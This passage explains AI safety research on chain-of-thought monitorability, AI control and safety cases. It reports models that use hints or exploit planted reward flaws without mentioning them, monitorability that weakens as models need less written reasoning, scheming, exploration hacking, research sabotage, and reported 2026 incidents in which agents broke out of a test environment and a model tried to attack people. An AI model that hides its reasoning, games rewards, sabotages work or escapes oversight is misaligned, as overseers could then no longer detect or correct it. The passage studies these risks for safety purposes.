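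These models had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that had. They used six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one option, and corrected for answers that switch by chance. Suppose that after the hint appears, 30 answers switch to the hinted option and 10 in total switch to the two remaining options. About five switches to each option seem to be due to chance, so the hint explains about 25 of the 30. If the reasoning mentions the hint in six of the 30 cases, the corrected rate of mentioning it is 6/25, or 24%.

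When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. More reinforcement learning raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. Models trained in six settings with a planted flaw in the scoring learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of those settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

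Rates like these make silence weak evidence. Say a model cheats in 10% of runs, and its reasoning reveals the cheating 25% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Among runs where the reasoning reveals nothing, the share with cheating is:

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

Reading the reasoning has barely lowered the evaluator's estimate. If the reasoning revealed 90% of cheating, the estimate would fall to about 1.1%. An open statement of intent to cheat is much more informative than reasoning that doesn't mention cheating, because a model that doesn't intend to cheat has little reason to say it does.

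The hint tests may also be too pessimistic. A model can use a simple hint without mentioning it in writing, because copying an answer takes no work. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR used hints so complicated that models had to work through them in writing, and the reasoning then almost always showed that they had used the hint. Planning a serious attack is more like working through a complicated hint than copying an answer, but many of the shortcuts that models take in tests are closer to copying.

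### The case for reading it anyway

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on this difference. The paper, by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, examines whether reading a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour, which is a lower standard than complete faithfulness. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* more broadly, as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, its outputs and other evidence.

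Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to hope that written reasoning can reveal some of what a model is thinking. First, a language model can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it writes the next word. To do a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so on hard enough tasks some of its thinking must pass through the text. Second, models tend to write out their plans even when they don't have to, and researchers have already caught misbehaviour by reading what they wrote.

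The second reason depends on habit, which training can change. Reinforcement learning that rewards only results does nothing to keep a model's reasoning in readable English. If developers reward reasoning for looking harmless, the reasoning may come to look harmless while the behaviour stays the same. The first reason is more robust, but it wouldn't apply to a new kind of model that did its long calculations without words. Korbak and colleagues therefore ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. They don't claim that reading the reasoning is enough, since some harmful acts need very little thought.

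### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) supplied such a measurement. A second model, the monitor, reads the first model's reasoning and answers a question about its behaviour. Some tests add something to the prompt, as in the hint experiments, and ask whether it influenced the answer. Others ask which of several methods the model used, or whether its work has a particular flaw. The score multiplies two rates:

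score = share of real cases flagged × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. One that flags 90% of real cases and clears 95% of innocent ones scores about 0.86.

Even with a score that good, if 100 of 10,000 runs involve cheating, the monitor will catch 90 of them but also flag 495 innocent runs. Only about 15% of its alarms will be real, and the evaluator will still have to read 585 transcripts, though that is far fewer than 10,000.

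OpenAI found that most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors given the models' reasoning did better than those given only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not noticeably reduce monitorability, which eases one of Korbak and colleagues' main worries.

That result is now a year old, and newer ones are worse. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might weaken. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon less monitorable than its predecessors, and that OpenAI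 found a significant drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

In one test that bears on the sturdier reason for hope, AISI gave models maths problems and didn't let them write out any working. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about six minutes, while GPT-6 Astra solved ones that would take about 40 minutes. These times are estimates, but a model that can do this much without writing has less need to write out its reasoning where people can read it.

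AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that takes long reasoning or is hard to hide. An evaluator can reasonably expect a week-long scheme to leave traces in the written reasoning. Deciding to take a forbidden shortcut in a test needs far less thought than a 40-minute maths problem, so to catch that the evaluator also has to check the model's actions.

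## Where does AI control fit, and how does evidence become a safety argument?

A company that wants its coding model to merge changes without human review has to explain why the model's test scores, and whatever else the company knows about it, show that this is safe. Engineers call this explanation a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965.

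Suppose the company claims that the model can't plant a security flaw that its reviewers would miss. Its evidence is that the model tried 50 times and failed. The company still has to explain why those failures support the claim. Fifty failures only rule out a success rate above about 6%, and even that assumes the test resembled real work and the model did its best. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published sketch about cyberattacks for presenting a claim and evidence without an argument connecting them.

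### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides the arguments a developer can make into four kinds. Feakins and colleagues note that the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, both draw on this paper to define a safety case.

| Kind of argument | What the company would say about its model | Where the evidence comes from |
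| --- | --- | --- |
| Inability | It couldn't do serious harm even without safeguards | Dangerous-capability tests, such as those by Phuong and colleagues, and METR's time horizons |
| Control | It couldn't do serious harm with our safeguards in place | Capability tests, plus tests of the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | It could do serious harm but won't | Tests of behaviour, and research on training methods such as debate and weak-to-strong generalization |
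| Deference | AI advisers at least as reliable as our own experts say it is safe | Very little so far |

An inability argument requires the model to fail tasks that are easier than the real threat, such as those in Kinniment and colleagues' 2023 study, even after extra training on them. Such arguments are ceasing to hold as models become more capable. Anthropic's strongest models have passed its first threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, so the company has to rely on safeguards.

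A trustworthiness argument needs reliable tests of a model's behaviour in many situations, and a reason to expect the same behaviour in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes the tests less reliable, and research on training has not yet provided that reason. A model's written reasoning can support either a trustworthiness argument or a control argument, and Clymer and colleagues list it under both.

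Deference requires AI advisers that are trustworthy and good at judging safety. When METR asked models to design AI evaluations in 2026, its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Nobody has verified that the AI systems now overseeing other AI systems are trustworthy. Some developers depend on AI judgement anyway. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

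Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down the table as models become more capable. They rated sixteen example arguments for practicality, maximum strength and usefulness with very powerful systems, and none got the top rating on all three.

Combining arguments can strengthen a safety case. If two arguments each have a 5% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is only 0.25%. But inability and control arguments both depend on knowing what the model can do, so underestimating its capabilities could undermine both.

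### What control contributes

Control matters most when a company can no longer argue that its model is incapable of serious harm but can't yet show that it is trustworthy. Students on MAIA's course learn why safety claims are easier to evaluate on the assumption that the model is *scheming*, or secretly working against its developers. The company then only has to test what the model could do despite the safeguards, which is easier than finding out what the model wants.

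Three works are the usual starting points. *AI Control* (Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) proposes ways of using a model that are meant to stay safe even if the model tries to subvert them. In the 2024 Redwood Research essay *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt argue that AI companies have a duty to put such safeguards in place. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) lays out how a developer could argue that its safeguards are good enough.

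Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that nobody had demonstrated a safety case of this kind, though they said so in passing in a review of earlier work, and a company might have an unpublished one. Even a finished case would probably involve a lot of judgement. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case* says that its writer no longer expects control evaluations to mechanically produce a reliable limit on risk.

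Bodkin and colleagues see control as an addition to human understanding, not a replacement for it. They argue that people have to understand control systems, which are also software, before they can rely on them.

### Is it enough to test the finished model?

Most published AI safety cases argue that a finished model is safe because its developer tested it and found nothing seriously wrong. Feakins and colleagues think this leaves out too much. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, not just because they passed their flight tests. They argue that an AI safety case should likewise cover earlier decisions, such as what to leave out of the training data, and that the developer should keep it up to date until the system is retired. Otherwise it may become what engineers call "paper safety", a document used to rubber-stamp a decision.

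Feakins and colleagues see a similar worry in Greenblatt's criticism of safety cases. Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

The comparison with aircraft is limited because an engineer can calculate the load a wing will bear, but nobody can work out from a training plan how a model will behave. So a developer could document every decision carefully and still be wrong about the result. A better theory of training would help, and one safety case tries to build on such a theory.

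### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent that works inside an AI company and is somewhat better than people at AI research. The agent runs for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, does work that would take a person a week or two, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The paper mainly examines the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

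The case has four premises, and it needs all of them:

| Premise | Evidence by late 2026 | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well | Some, from small experiments and maths problems | Assurance that training hasn't missed much better strategies |
| An agent that plays well gives correct answers nearly all the time | A proof for part of the claim, and mixed experiments with judges | Evidence that human judgements are good enough and that real arguments are stable |
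| The agent stays this accurate in use | A plan, but no demonstration | A working system of continual training |
| The agent's remaining errors can't add up to a disaster | Reasoning about an imagined setting | A measured error rate, and a count of the errors sabotage would take |

If an agent's rewards level off, that doesn't show that the agent has learned to play well. It may have settled on a mediocre strategy, or avoided trying some of the strategies that would have earned more. Jang, Falck and colleagues conclude in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) that such avoidance could make training fail in sufficiently capable models. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule it out reliably, but one of their ideas is to freeze the agent and keep training its opponent. If the agent's reward hardly falls, it was probably already playing close to its best.

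The premise about correct answers is harder to test, because the company needs debate for questions whose answers it can't check. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary process that explores every possible argument and counterargument and asks human judges about each one. This process would be impractical to run, but if it would give correct answers, and debate gives nearly the same answers, then debate's answers are correct too.

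When they wrote the sketch, they had no proof that debate could match this process even when a debater uses obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since proved this for prover-estimator debate, assuming the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in its parts don't overturn the conclusion. Nobody has shown that arguments about AI research are usually stable.

The imaginary process might also get things wrong. Its judges may share a bias, and it could reject a good idea that a researcher can't defend step by step. Worse, a term could change meaning from one part of an argument to another, and a judge who sees only one part wouldn't notice.

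To keep the agent accurate in use, the company would go on holding debates about its answers and actions, and retrain it on the results. This works only if mistakes do little damage before the next update. If the worst single action would cost ρ, and the agent takes k actions between updates, the most it can cost the company in that time is:

ρ × k

If an agent's worst action would cost the company $1,000 and it takes 100 actions between updates, it could cost the company at most $100,000 before the next update. But if one action could cause a catastrophe, retraining afterwards would be too late. Buhl and colleagues accept that their case doesn't cover such high-stakes uses.

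The last premise depends on how many errors the agent makes. If an agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being bad, the chance of the ten or more bad actions it would need to sabotage a paper is about one in nine million. If the error rate is 1%, the chance is 54%. The safety case therefore needs a good estimate of the error rate, but the average isn't enough if errors cluster. Ten runs would also average 0.1% if nine had no bad actions and one had the ten needed for sabotage.

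Even fairly good evidence for each premise would leave a lot of doubt. If each were 90% likely to be true, independently of the others, all four would hold with probability:

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

If a premise is false, the argument no longer rules out a disaster, though one may not happen. Still, 66% is far from the 0.1% chance of catastrophe that Clymer and colleagues give as an example of a standard. Buhl and colleagues say that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They present it mainly as a way to find out which research is missing, and it does that well.

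### Does control address the wrong risk?

An agent's research may be wrong because the agent is scheming or because it made a mistake that nobody noticed. *The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025) argues that the unnoticed mistake is the bigger danger. Wentworth expects most of the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of power to come from superintelligence, not from the first AI systems that can greatly speed up research. In his view, those earlier systems matter mainly because people will ask them how to make superintelligence safe.

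Wentworth fears that early AI systems will produce "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first but is wrong. A company might believe it had solved the alignment problem, build superintelligence and discover the error too late. Control wouldn't prevent this, because the failure doesn't involve scheming. Wentworth calls estimates of a 2% to 20% chance that early systems scheme successfully "pretty sensible", but he thinks the later risk is much larger.

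Buck Shlegeris, one of the main advocates of control, replied that this was a reasonable account of control's limits but a poor argument for giving control less than about 20% of safety research effort. He doesn't claim that control is a complete plan, but he thinks stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale is clearly worthwhile, whatever comes later. He also counts getting useful research out of a scheming model as part of control, although control researchers had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes.

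A simple calculation shows how much depends on the later risk:

chance of avoiding disaster = (1 − early risk) × (1 − later risk)

In the LessWrong discussion of *The Case Against AI Control Research*, a commenter supposed that the early risk was 10% and the later risk 99%, which leaves a 0.9% chance of avoiding disaster. Removing the early risk would raise that chance only to 1%, while cutting the later risk to 98% would double it to 1.8%. If the later risk were 20%, removing the early risk would raise the chance from 72% to 80%, while cutting the later risk by one point would raise it only to 72.9%.

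These figures don't measure how hard either risk is to reduce. The commenter assumed that money would do about as much good in either field and concluded that both deserved billions of dollars.

About eight months after Shlegeris replied, Wentworth wrote that they had found their main disagreement but hadn't debated it. Wentworth expects scheming by early systems to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

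Evidence from 2026 gives both of them some support. Models have improved fastest on work that is easy to check, as Wentworth's argument would predict. But in July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a test. Safeguards are worth having even if neither incident involved scheming, and Shlegeris had pointed out that control can help with some other dangers too.

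Critics of control are not the only people who worry about slop. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Buhl, Pfau and Irving helped to write, warns that AI agents could produce "compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments" without intending to deceive. Training favours the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, and agents built from the same model may make the same ones. Even correct findings could lead to an overconfident conclusion if someone combines them badly, which is a danger for any safety case.

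Automated research has had some successes, but Chen and colleagues caution that their agents' results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Wentworth also doubts that most current alignment methods will work on much more advanced systems.
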